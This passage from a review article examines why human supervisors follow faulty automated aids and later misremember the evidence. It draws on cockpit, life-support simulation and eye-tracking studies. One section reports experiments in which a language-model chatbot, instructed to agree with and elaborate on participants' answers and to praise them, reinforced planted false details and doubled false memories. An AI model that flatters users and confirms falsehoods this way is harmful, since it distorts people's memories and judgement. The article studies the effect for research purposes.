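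Guo and colleagues also distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Someone could follow it as often as they should and still do badly by accepting its mistakes and rejecting its good advice. However, their method requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, so it is poorly suited to cockpit alarms.

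Even people who reason perfectly can make worse decisions with an aid. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who updates their beliefs correctly after receiving advice and then decides how much effort to put into checking. Advice can lower the average quality of the final decision when there are three or more possible states, but not when there are only two, such as fire or no fire. The advice may make the person confident enough to skip a check that they would otherwise have made and that would have led to a better choice. The measure of quality counts only the result of the decision, not the effort saved.

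An engine emergency can have three states, since the left engine, the right engine or neither may be failing. Perfectly rational crews with an electronic checklist could therefore check less and shut down the wrong engine more often than crews with a paper one. But the result concerns averages over all advice, good and bad, whereas most experiments report what people did when the advice was wrong.

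Neither argument easily excuses the students in Skitka's first experiment, who could tell good directives from bad ones by looking at their instruments.

### Three scenarios with the reliability stated

Students in Skitka's scenario studies did not have to check the gauges themselves, because they read what both the computer and the gauges indicated. Scores could range from −1, for always following the gauges, to +1, for always following the computer.

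| Scenario | Students | Mean score | Plausible range for the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with a failing engine | 70 | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| Car that may be overheating | 69 | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Nuclear reactor that may be overheating | 61 | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.20 |

The aircraft study gives the most precise estimate. Even at the top of its range, students would have followed the computer in only about 55 percent of their choices, so a large average preference for computers is unlikely. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference, and it shouldn't have, because turning off the wrong engine is equally bad whether the computer or the gauges recommended it.

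Skitka gives the highest level of reliability as 90 percent in the descriptions of the questions and 99 percent elsewhere. This discrepancy has little bearing on the average scores, but it affects how clear the choices were. If the two engines were equally likely to be faulty, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time disagreed with one that is right 80 percent of the time, the odds would be 2.25 to 1 that the more reliable source was right. At 99 percent, the odds would be about 25 to 1.

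### A preference for doing something

The near-zero averages in the car and reactor studies conceal a strong pattern: students tended to side with whichever source called for action.

In the reactor study, students were about as willing to choose an emergency shutdown when the computer recommended it as when the gauges indicated the problem instead. They chose it about 68 percent of the time in the first case (average score 0.36) and about 69 percent in the second (average score −0.38).

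The preference also depended on risk. In the car study, students tended to stop the car in a safe neighborhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the reactor study, they preferred a shutdown more strongly when overheating could release radioactivity than when it posed no danger to health.

Skitka calls this an action bias because some students chose to act on the less reliable source. But a sensible person considers harm as well as reliability. Suppose the computer is right 80 percent of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90 percent of the time and read normal. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is:

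(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31 percent

Shutting down is then the better choice if missing a real fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Missing a fault would surely be that much worse when a mistake could expose the public to radioactivity. In both studies, the effects of risk were in the direction this calculation predicts.

But real reactors seldom overheat. If the chance of overheating was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, the same two reports would leave it at less than 1 in 2,000, and a shutdown that could cut off power to thousands of homes for hours would be harder to defend. Skitka did not tell the students how common faults were, so we cannot tell from the study whether they were biased towards action or reasonably cautious.

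A preference for action could produce many commission errors. The aid in Skitka's flight task always prompted students to act, and they faced almost no penalty for pressing an unnecessary button. The pilots who saw the false fire message also had to choose between acting and waiting. But the wrong-engine emergency is harder to explain this way, since a crew that simply wanted to act could have shut down the other engine. A preference for action also can't explain omission errors, in which people do too little.

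If pilots shut down engines after false fire alerts because they prefer to act, they should be about as ready to do so when a colleague reports a fire as when the automated aid does. If they are instead relying on the aid reasonably, they should follow whichever source has the better record.

### What the scenarios left out

Skitka took the near-zero averages as evidence against discounting and concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look at the instruments.

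This inference is strongest for the flight task. All the students with the aid correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate, and on average they estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82 percent of the time. If they had seen the gauges and chosen the more reliable source, as the students in the aircraft scenario mostly did, they would have ignored the false directives.

The charge that people discount other evidence is weaker for supervisors who have to learn how reliable an aid is. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, a person might reasonably believe that the aid is right 95 percent of the time. If they think a gauge is right 90 percent of the time, they will follow the aid when the two disagree. Someone who knows the true figures may accuse them of discounting the gauge, but they may have weighed both sources correctly given what they believed. The students in the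 scenarios had no such history with the computer.

They also had no other task and no deadline. Someone steering an aircraft may notice a normal temperature but lack the time to work out what it means for the alarm. It is unclear whether time pressure would make people favor the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites work by Rice and others (2008), in which people relied on automation more under time pressure, and by Rieger and Manzey (2022), in which they relied on it less.

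Opposite preferences could also cancel out in these averages. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier work by Skitka in which people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow computer recommendations that contradicted the available information. That information was easy to reach, much as in the scenarios. A later study, in which people had to be more vigilant to find the information, showed only a weak relationship between this belief and commission errors. The belief may therefore matter mainly when people have seen the contrary cue, and much less when most of them never look at it.

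## Whether supervisors who erred had taken in the contrary evidence

Students who read that a computer and a gauge disagreed mostly sided with the more reliable one. But someone who accepts an aid's wrong diagnosis during a task may not realise that anything contradicts it. Manzey and colleagues investigated this in two experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system that shows a reading only after a click.

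### Students who made every check and still erred

In the first experiment, 42 students each worked with one of three aids, and 14 worked without one. The aids gave identical diagnoses but differed in how much of the response they automated. The simplest left the student to plan and carry out the response. Another listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried them out as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis.

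All three aids helped when they were correct. Students with an aid ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91 percent for students without one. Those with the most automated aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct repair, while the other aided students took about 28 seconds. Their speed seems to have come partly from less thorough checking. For the most complex faults, most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions that would have settled the diagnosis.

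Even so, the aided students completed 93.5 percent of the necessary checks, with no significant decline over the three blocks. They cut back only on useful but nonessential readings, which Manzey and colleagues regard as an efficient use of effort.

When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of these, six had the simplest aid, seven had the one that listed actions, and five had the most automated one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that more automation leads to more commission errors. All but one of the students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough to diagnose it from.

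Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of necessary checks made by students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it. If skipped checks caused the errors, the students who followed it should have made fewer. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, only about a fifth of the students who erred had opened every relevant reading, but that is a harder standard to meet.

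When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply on the reading, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. Both groups had worked at the same pace while the aid was right, so the students who erred were not simply hasty readers.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of these students still clicked on the right readings out of routine but no longer paid attention to what appeared. The average times showed no sign that they had paused to consider a contradiction.

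Two things weaken the timing evidence. The average covers all 18 students who erred, including the seven who had skipped checks, so a few could have completed every check, slowed down and then overruled what they saw without it showing. Students who rejected a diagnosis also had to find the real fault before ordering a repair, which probably accounts for some of their extra time. A student who noticed a low flow but promptly decided that the aid was right would have had no other fault to look for, and so no reason to slow down.

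### What they could report a moment later

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation after the final wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. All 88 students used the most automated aid. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, each had first passed a 45-minute test in diagnosing faults by hand, which means few of them can have erred because they did not understand the readings.

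Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the two experiments provide 29 commission errors in total.

| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Left out at least one necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Made every check but could not report the readings correctly | Not asked | 4 |
| Made every check and reported the contradiction correctly | Not asked | 1 |
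| Total who made every check | 11 | 5 |
| Total who erred | 18 | 11 |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not report how they compared. The one student who described all the contrary evidence correctly could not give a clear reason for following the aid, and is the only one of the 29 known to have discounted a contrary cue.

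Ordinary forgetting does not easily explain the four wrong reports. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who checked fully and still erred. If poor recall were unrelated to the error, at least four of the eight students with poor recall would be among those five only about once in 5,000 times.

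But the 77 also had better reason to remember the readings, because they had just used them to reject the diagnosis. Students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis would have been a fairer comparison for the four. If many of those students could not report the readings either, poor recall would be normal after a routine check, and weaker evidence that the four had missed something the 77 saw.

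The researchers also asked their questions after the student had decided, so a student might have noticed that the flow was low, dismissed it, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered the flow as normal. This would have to happen within moments, but it is possible, since one of Smith and colleagues' pilots misremembered an airspeed less than 30 seconds after repeating it aloud.

The most serious limitation is the small number of students. Four out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent, so among people who check fully and still err, discounting could be very rare or could account for most of the errors. The 11 such students in the first experiment would have been a much better sample, but nobody asked them what they had seen.

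The evidence on skipped checks is firmer. Across the two experiments, 13 of the 29 students who erred had skipped a necessary check, so incomplete checking was common but did not account for all the errors. Some of those 13 may also have looked at a contrary reading without taking it in, since a student who skipped one check could still have opened a reading that contradicted the aid.

### Missed or misread

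The three false reports of a normal flow could have come from inattention or confirmation bias. When discussing the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues thought confirmation bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid.

That argument shows only that an unbiased student would have read the numbers correctly, so it does not rule out confirmation bias. The wrong reports also fit confirmation bias well. A standard nitrogen flow was a sign of the fault that the aid had wrongly diagnosed, so all three students who misreported the flow erred in the aid's favour. People who misread a gauge because of what they expect would open it, move on at their usual pace and report it wrongly, as these students did.

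However, "standard" is also the obvious guess for a student who took nothing in. A better test would use a wrong diagnosis that implies an abnormal flow when the real flow is normal. Students who were guessing would then report a normal flow, while students who misread the gauge to fit the diagnosis would report an abnormal one. The test would still be imperfect, because a student who had seen nothing could infer an abnormal flow from the diagnosis.

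Manzey and colleagues compare looking without seeing to inattentional blindness. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe the best-known demonstration of this blindness, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999). People followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

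The comparison is imperfect because the gorilla was irrelevant to the viewers' task, so they had good reason to ignore it, whereas the students had clicked specifically to see the nitrogen flow. A closer parallel is the Spanair 5022 accident, another of Mumaw and Billman's examples, in which the crew looked specifically to check whether the flaps were extended for take-off but did not notice that the setting was wrong. Crews make this check on every flight and almost always find the flaps set correctly, so they have good reason to expect the right setting.

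Mumaw and Billman attribute inattentional blindness partly to such expectations, which makes it similar to confirmation bias. The two explanations differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. If students pay little attention to readings because checks nearly always turn out well, they should miss all kinds of abnormal readings, including ones unrelated to the aid's diagnosis. If the diagnosis distorts what they read, their mistakes should tend to agree with it. The researchers asked only about readings that contradicted the aid, and for those both explanations predict the same mistake.

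### Trust and earlier failures

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid affects trust, checking and errors. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the others received 20. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each of the four groups followed that final diagnosis.

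| Experience with the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 | 3 |
| Earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 | 2 |

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine errors to two, in either direction, about one time in 20 by an exact test. This is reasonable but not strong evidence that an earlier failure protects people.

Students did not err more often after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, contrary to what we would expect if success makes people careless. Among those who had seen no failure, errors were fewer after the longer run, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

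Changes in trust were closer to what the researchers expected. In the long sessions, trust rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure, then fell sharply when the aid failed. Among students who saw the aid fail at the start, trust dropped immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

Over the long sessions, trust in the aid recovered among students who had met an early failure and kept growing among those who had not, but neither group's rate of checking changed significantly. Students who had met an early failure made 97.4 percent of the necessary checks, and the others made 92.0 percent.

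Manzey and colleagues infer that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. Good experience increased trust without reducing the number of checks, which raises a question about learned carelessness. The longer run of correct diagnoses did not produce more errors, which is evidence against the possibility that students kept clicking out of habit while paying less and less attention to what they saw.

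It is also unclear whether more complete checking protected the students who had met a failure. The researchers compared checking only in the long sessions, where the numbers of errors were nearly equal, at three and two. Most of the protection appeared in the short sessions, where none of the six students who erred had met an earlier failure. An early failure may have made students read more attentively rather than click more often, but the log could not record attention.

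### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Evidence from cockpits comes mostly from studies of the mode display, which shows what the flight automation is currently doing. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots would notice when this display was wrong during an hour-long simulated flight. According to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the FAA, the experimenters three times made the display show a mode that did not belong in that part of the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one of the three occasions, noticed that anything was wrong.

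These pilots were professionals using a realistic display, so looking at an indication without acting on it is not limited to students who have to click on hidden readings. Sarter describes the pilots as looking at the false modes without expressing surprise or confusion and without intervening. But the false modes did not change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who noticed one had nothing to correct. Some may have noticed an odd label and attributed it to the simulator.

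In another event in the same flight, after a change of cruising altitude, the automation entered a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent unless the pilot took an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the aircraft was in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode and did not change it.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, so it is unlikely that they had understood the warning sign and dismissed it. Mumaw and Billman say the nine may have been unaware of the mode, or seen it without understanding what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw had already raised the second possibility in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a presentation of what appears to be the same study. That study included a test of the pilots' knowledge of the automation after the flight. Failing to understand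 what they saw is a less likely explanation for the AutoCAMS students, who had shown in training that they could interpret the readings.

None of these pilots made a commission error, because no aid had given them a false instruction. The study therefore cannot show how often people follow false advice because they looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

Sarter's report includes two other studies of what pilots look at and remember. Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded 12 pilots' eye movements during 418 changes of automation mode. The pilots never looked at the display to check about 40 percent of the changes, so failing to look at all is also common in cockpits, even though the display is always in view. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments showed. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They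 often knew that some automatic mode was active but not which one, so a person can take in part of an indication and miss the part that matters. They also tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they later recalled correctly, which supports using viewing time as a rough sign of attention.

Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, studied ten airline crews in a NASA simulator. In 27 or 28 flights (the paper gives both totals), another aircraft moved into the crew's path and appeared on the navigation display. In 13 of these flights, neither pilot mentioned the aircraft, at least until it was visible on the runway, and Dill and Young treated these as apparent cases of inattentional blindness. At least one pilot was looking at the display about 27 percent of the time during the conflicts, usually for three and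 a half to four seconds at a time.

However, the researchers recorded only whether a pilot was looking at the display, not whether the pilot was looking at the symbol for the intruding aircraft. Some crews may have been reading another part of the display and never looked at the contrary cue. The result also depended heavily on the situation. Crews noticed the intruder in nine of the ten flights where it converged early, but in only one of the seven where it turned quickly across their path. A general habit of inattention would not produce so large a difference, so the way the display presented the conflict, or what crews took to be normal in a simulator, probably mattered too.

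More recently, Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, tried to distinguish these failures as they happened. They had 26 postgraduate students monitor simulated air traffic and record any warnings that appeared. The researchers classed an error as overlooking if the student never looked at the warning, as looking without seeing if the student looked but did not respond, and as misinterpretation if the student responded but recorded the warning wrongly. Eye movements differed markedly between the categories, and a machine-learning model distinguished the three kinds of error from each other and from correct detections with up to 80 percent precision. Part of that success was to be expected, because the researchers had used eye movements to define one of the categories.

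Li and colleagues' method could help researchers study commission errors, since it separates a missed cue from a misread one, which the questions in AutoCAMS did not do well. It identifies discounting less easily, because a student who sees a warning and decides that it doesn't matter may also give no response, and would then count as not having seen it. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by telling students to report every warning they noticed, whether or not it seemed important, but a supervisor who silently discounts a gauge reading has no such instruction.

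## How and when a memory of absent cues is formed

Two-thirds of the pilots who obeyed the false fire message later described signs of fire that had not been present. The false details entered their accounts at some point between their first glance at the instruments and the questions after the flight.

Suppose a pilot recalls a high engine temperature, although the gauge read normal throughout. This could have happened in at least five ways:

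- Misperception: the pilot looked at the gauge and took the reading to be high.
- Stored inference: the pilot did not read the gauge, concluded from the alarm that the engine must be hot, and later remembered the conclusion as a reading.
- Reconstruction: the pilot kept no clear memory of the gauge and, when asked, worked out what it must have shown from knowledge of engine fires.
- Justification: the pilot needed a reason for the shutdown and produced one, sincerely or not.
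- Suggestion: a person or machine mentioned a high temperature, and the pilot later took this for something they had seen.

These origins lead to different predictions about when the error appears, how confident people are, and what people who rejected the alarm should remember.

| Origin | When the false reading first appears | Confidence | People who rejected the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Before the decision, and only if the person looked | As high as for a correct reading | Seldom make the error, since a misread gauge is a reason to obey |
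| Stored inference | Before the decision, even for gauges the person never checked | High if the person was sure of the fire | May make it if they believed in the fire for a while |
| Reconstruction | When the person first has to fill a gap, so more often after a delay | Usually lower, with little detail | Err the other way and recall odd readings as normal |
| Justification | After the decision, when the person needs a reason | High in public, lower if admitting doubt costs nothing | Recall no fire, but may exaggerate how healthy the engine looked |
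| Suggestion | After the message or question that mentions the detail | Higher if somebody confirms the detail | Make it about as often as those who obeyed |

The predictions about confidence are the least reliable, because people can become very sure of something they have only inferred. The last column would be more useful, but every pilot in the solo study shut down the engine.

### Filling gaps from knowledge of fires

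People partly rebuild a past event when they recall it, an idea that *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) traces to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. They do this using a schema, their organised knowledge of what usually happens in events of that kind. A pilot's schema of an engine fire includes a high temperature. If the pilot remembers a fire but not the gauge, "high" is the natural answer to a question about what it showed.

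A schema explains where the high temperature comes from, but not why the pilot claims to have seen it. To make that claim, the pilot must also fail at source monitoring, which means judging where a memory came from. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), a paper about memory in AI agents, summarizes Johnson and others (1993) as describing failures in which people confuse what they were told with what they observed. Schacter and Dodson, in *Misattribution, false recognition and the sins of memory*, link this kind of misattribution to false recognition of episodes that never occurred. A pilot whose source monitoring worked would say that the temperature was presumably high, which would not count as a phantom memory.

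Source monitoring seems especially hard when a person and a machine have each done part of the work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and then elaborated them, with or without AI at each stage. They later identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4 percent of the time if they had used no AI, and 79.3 percent if they had used it at both stages. If they had used AI for the idea but elaborated it alone, the figure was only 37.7 percent. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 percent, so these participants must have tended to claim the AI's ideas as their own. A pilot who gets the idea of a fire from an alarm and fills in the details alone is in a similar position. But the pilot's mistake is to confuse an inference with an observation, which the experiment did not measure.

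Smith and colleagues used the "frame," a concept closely related to the schema, to explain how their 20 pilots diagnosed the failed vacuum pump. They borrowed the term from Marvin Minsky, who used it for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation. A pilot's frame for a nose-down descent lists possible causes, such as ice or a loss of power, and expected readings, such as rising airspeed. A frame can also contain default values, which a person assumes when information is missing. Three pilots assumed by default that the aircraft was descending straight ahead, and one of them pictured an instrument reading consistent with this.

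The researchers had asked the pilots whether they had visualised an instrument panel and what was on it, so this pilot may have known that the picture was imaginary. If the pilot had forgotten a week later that it was imaginary, they could have had a phantom memory of seeing the instrument.

The pilot who repeated that the airspeed was increasing soon recalled it as constant, which shows that reconstruction can happen before a debriefing. Smith and colleagues think this pilot was reviewing the symptoms to test the idea of a level descent, but reconstructed them using that same idea, which made the test circular.

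After the diagnosis, Smith and colleagues also asked the pilots to recall everything they could about the flight. Nineteen of the 20 remembered the increasing airspeed and falling altitude. Sixteen remembered that the artificial horizon had shown the aircraft level, the reading that revealed the fault. The four who forgot it all believed that the aircraft was descending nose-down, and none reached a diagnosis.

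Ten other pilots also believed the aircraft was in a straight nose-down descent but remembered the level reading. They had concluded that the artificial horizon or its vacuum supply was faulty, so the reading fitted their explanation. This pattern agrees with the schema account, but it also has a simpler explanation, since people remember information better after using it to solve a problem. The four pilots forgot a cue that contradicted their belief, which differs from phantom memories, where pilots remembered supporting cues that were absent. A person who forgets that a temperature was normal must still fill in the missing reading before reporting that it was high.

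Arkes and Harkness addressed this question more directly in a 1980 paper on how making a diagnosis affects the later recognition of symptoms. Smith and colleagues cite it, together with Bartlett, to support the view that people distort their recall of evidence to fit the hypothesis they have adopted. Recognition tests suit this problem because a researcher can mix the symptoms people met with absent ones, some typical of the diagnosis and some not. If making a diagnosis distorts memory, people who made one should falsely recognise the typical absent symptoms more often than people who read the same case without diagnosing it. A general tendency to say yes would increase false recognition of both typical and atypical symptoms.

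Even a clear result would not show when the distortion occurred. Someone who wrongly recognises a symptom may have inferred it while making the diagnosis, or may be relying on the diagnosis later to answer the recognition question.

### Looking with a diagnosis already in mind

Leblanc (2000), in the thesis *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, found that merely suggesting a diagnosis substantially affected which features clinicians reported from a patient's appearance. Varying the suggestion's credibility, adding a second suggestion, or reducing the number of alternatives had a large effect on the clinicians' conclusions but a relatively small effect on the features they reported.

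This does not fit the justification account well. If clinicians listed features mainly to defend their conclusions, the lists should have changed when the conclusions did. It makes more sense if the suggestion influenced what the clinicians saw, or how they labelled it, before they settled on an answer.

The thesis also complicates the prediction about people who reject an alarm. When Leblanc later suggested a competing diagnosis, the clinicians did not reinterpret what they had seen. Similarly, a pilot who takes a slight vibration for a sign of fire might still remember a strong vibration after deciding there was no fire. A few false memories among people who left the engine running would therefore not rule out misperception.

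The analogy is weaker for gauges because they require less interpretation than a patient's skin or posture. Misperception is therefore a less plausible explanation for a remembered temperature reading than for a remembered smell of smoke, unless the pilot only glanced at the display.

### A low flow that students reported as normal

The three AutoCAMS students wrongly reported a standard nitrogen flow right after accepting the aid's diagnosis. False reports can therefore arise almost at once, without slow decay or days of thinking about the fault or discussing it with colleagues. But Manzey and colleagues asked their questions after the decision, so misperception, stored inference and a quick reconstruction all remain possible. Justification is also possible but seems less likely, because the questions were about what the students had checked and what the readings showed, not whether they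 had been right to accept the diagnosis.

The students' error also differs from the pilots' in what a person must remember to make it. Someone who noticed nothing unusual would say "the flow was normal" but would have no obvious reason to say "the temperature was high", which describes an event. The three reports are therefore weak evidence that people come to remember warning signs.

Phantom memories probably include two kinds of error, which researchers should count separately. One is a misreported reading, in which the cue was present but the person recalls the wrong value, as when a pilot remembers a normal temperature as high. The other is an added cue, in which the person recalls something that did not occur, such as a smell of smoke in a simulator that produces no smells. Misperception can easily explain a misreported reading, but an added cue more likely comes from inference, suggestion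 or invention.

The distinction affects what an experimenter should ask. An experimenter who asks "What did the temperature gauge show?" can detect a misreported reading, but not a smell that the participant remembers and that was never there. Asking "What signs of fire did you notice?" can detect both errors, but it also implies that there were signs of fire.

### False details that machines supply

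Questions of this kind can create false memories by themselves. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a video of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates varied with the verb used in the question, such as "hit" or "collided".

Chan, Loftus and colleagues used a similar method to study interviews by chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other participants first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

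Some participants answered the questions on a written form, and some answered a chatbot that only presented the same questions. Others talked to a chatbot run by a large language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant said there was a camera, this chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants later remembered.

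| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Confirmation mattered more than the presence of a machine. The chatbot that agreed and elaborated produced more false memories than either the scripted chatbot or the written form, and the scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more than the form. Chan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a social robot that gave people false information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did.

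Participants in the control group received no misleading questions, yet they accepted about one false detail in ten at first and about one in five a week later. The first memory test may have contributed to the increase by mentioning the details. Over that week, the gap between the control group and the language-model group narrowed from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. A researcher who interviewed only the misled participants after a week would greatly overestimate how many of their errors came from the chatbot.

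Later experiments extended the finding to other kinds of false material. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images and, after an unrelated task, a second set. The second set contained the same images, AI-edited versions of them, or AI-generated videos based on either. People who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. They had seen the false details in the second set but remembered them as part of the first, a clear case of failed source monitoring.

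*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), by the same group, reported an experiment in which 180 people read an article and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-written police report on it. Errors in the report impaired people's memory of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Misleading suggestions may therefore affect memory more when people feel allied with the source, as a pilot might with a trusted aid.

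The effect on confidence differed between these experiments. Chan and colleagues found that the language-model chatbot roughly doubled confidence in false memories relative to the control group and left confidence in true ones unchanged. In *Slip Through the Chat*, the misleading material also lowered people's confidence in recalling accurate information, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. A researcher could not use confidence alone to tell a suggested memory from a reconstructed one.

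A fire alarm differs from these chatbots and images in two ways. The chatbot named the false car, but the alarm gives only a conclusion, so it can suggest a temperature only if the pilot has a schema that supplies one. The alarm also arrives while the gauges can still be read, so it can change what people look at and how they read it. In the experiments, the false material arrived after the original had gone and could change only what people remembered.

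Unlike the pilots, the participants had also not shut anything down in response to the false information. They had little to defend, but they still formed false memories. So people can misremember evidence without having a decision to justify, although having one may make the error more likely.

A post-flight interview resembles these experiments more than the alarm does. If an interviewer asks which other signs of fire the pilot noticed, the question presupposes that there were some, just as the chatbot's question presupposed a car. An interviewer who nods and writes down the answer might reinforce it.

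Some of the resulting reports may not be memories at all. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers tried to convince people that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children. A quarter of the participants reported a false memory, as did 35 percent in a larger replication in 2023. But a later analysis of the replication found that none of its participants had formed a fully false memory, as Neuroscience News reported in *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Many had described real events or expressed significant doubt about the false details. The share of pilots counted as having phantom memories could also shrink if researchers excluded everyone who said only that the engine must have been hot.

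### Asking before and after the decision

To find out when phantom memories form, researchers would need to ask supervisors about the instruments both before and after the decision. Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026), in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, used a comparable sequence. Their 184 participants watched a video and recalled it, received neutral or misleading information a day later, and then recalled the video again. The first recall shows what participants remembered before receiving any misleading information.

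Repeated questions could affect a supervisor's memory, so it would be better to question each person only once. In a simulator like AutoCAMS, which logs every reading a person opens, three groups could face a false fire alarm. One would answer questions before deciding whether to shut down the engine, another right after deciding, and the third the next day. Three more groups would fly the same route without an alarm and answer at the same times.

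Every participant would report what each of ten gauges had shown, five of them unrelated to fires. They could also answer "I did not look" or "I looked but do not remember". For each reading they gave, they would rate their confidence and say whether they had seen it or worked it out. A separate list of smells, sounds and warning lights, none of which had occurred, would test for false memories of cues.

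The alarm should be doubtful enough that about half the people reject it, because if everyone obeyed it there would be no comparison group. If 20 percent of people without an alarm and 45 percent of people with one falsely recall a sign of fire, researchers would need about 54 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing people who obeyed with people who refused would need about twice as many in each alarm group, or 486 people in all. Researchers could recruit that many student volunteers, but probably not that many airline pilots.

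If people who opened the temperature gauge reported a high reading before making their decision, and people without an alarm did not, misperception would be the most likely origin. If people who never opened the gauge claimed to have seen a high reading, they must have inferred it. If people reported false readings only after the decision, reconstruction or justification would be more likely. The groups without an alarm would show how often people make such errors without one.

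People who obey the alarm may differ from people who refuse, for example in how well they know the system. A study could avoid this problem by adding a group for whom the aid shuts down the engine by itself after the alarm. These people would believe just as strongly that there was a fire but would have no decision of their own to defend. If they recalled as many false signs as people who shut down the engine themselves, justification could not be the main cause.

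Researchers could also tell some people, just before the next-day questions, that the alarm had been false. People who reconstruct the readings from their belief in a fire should then recall fewer signs of fire. People who are justifying themselves should recall at least as many, because a needless shutdown is harder to defend. Any false signs that people still report could also be misperceptions or inferences they had already stored. Telling people about the false alarm might have an effect, because Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, found that warning people after they had encountered misinformation made them less likely to endorse it in a recognition test. If the warning only makes people more cautious, they should also report fewer correct readings from the five unrelated gauges.

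A final addition to the engine experiment would test source monitoring directly. In *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms*, participants read about a mildly depressed person and then about someone with more severe symptoms. The study tested whether learning that the first person had a genetic predisposition led participants to attribute the second person's symptoms to the first. In the engine experiment, all participants could watch a training film of a real fire with a few distinctive details, such as an unusual temperature value. Those who later remembered that value as part of their own flight would be confusing the two sources, since general knowledge of fires would be very unlikely to supply the exact number.

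The questions before the decision would remain the weakest part of the design. A person asked what the temperature gauge showed may realise that they never looked, and check it before deciding. Fewer people would then obey the alarm, so researchers could use that group's answers as evidence of what people believed at the time, but could not rely on its rate of commission errors. Some people might also infer a high temperature only because they were asked for a reading, so even the earliest answers might include a few reconstructions.

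## What reduces the errors, and what that shows about their cause

Attempts to reduce commission errors can also test explanations of their cause. Getting supervisors to look at the contrary cues should help if they err because they don't look, but much less if they look and then misread or dismiss what they see. The table shows what three explanations predict for the changes that researchers have studied.

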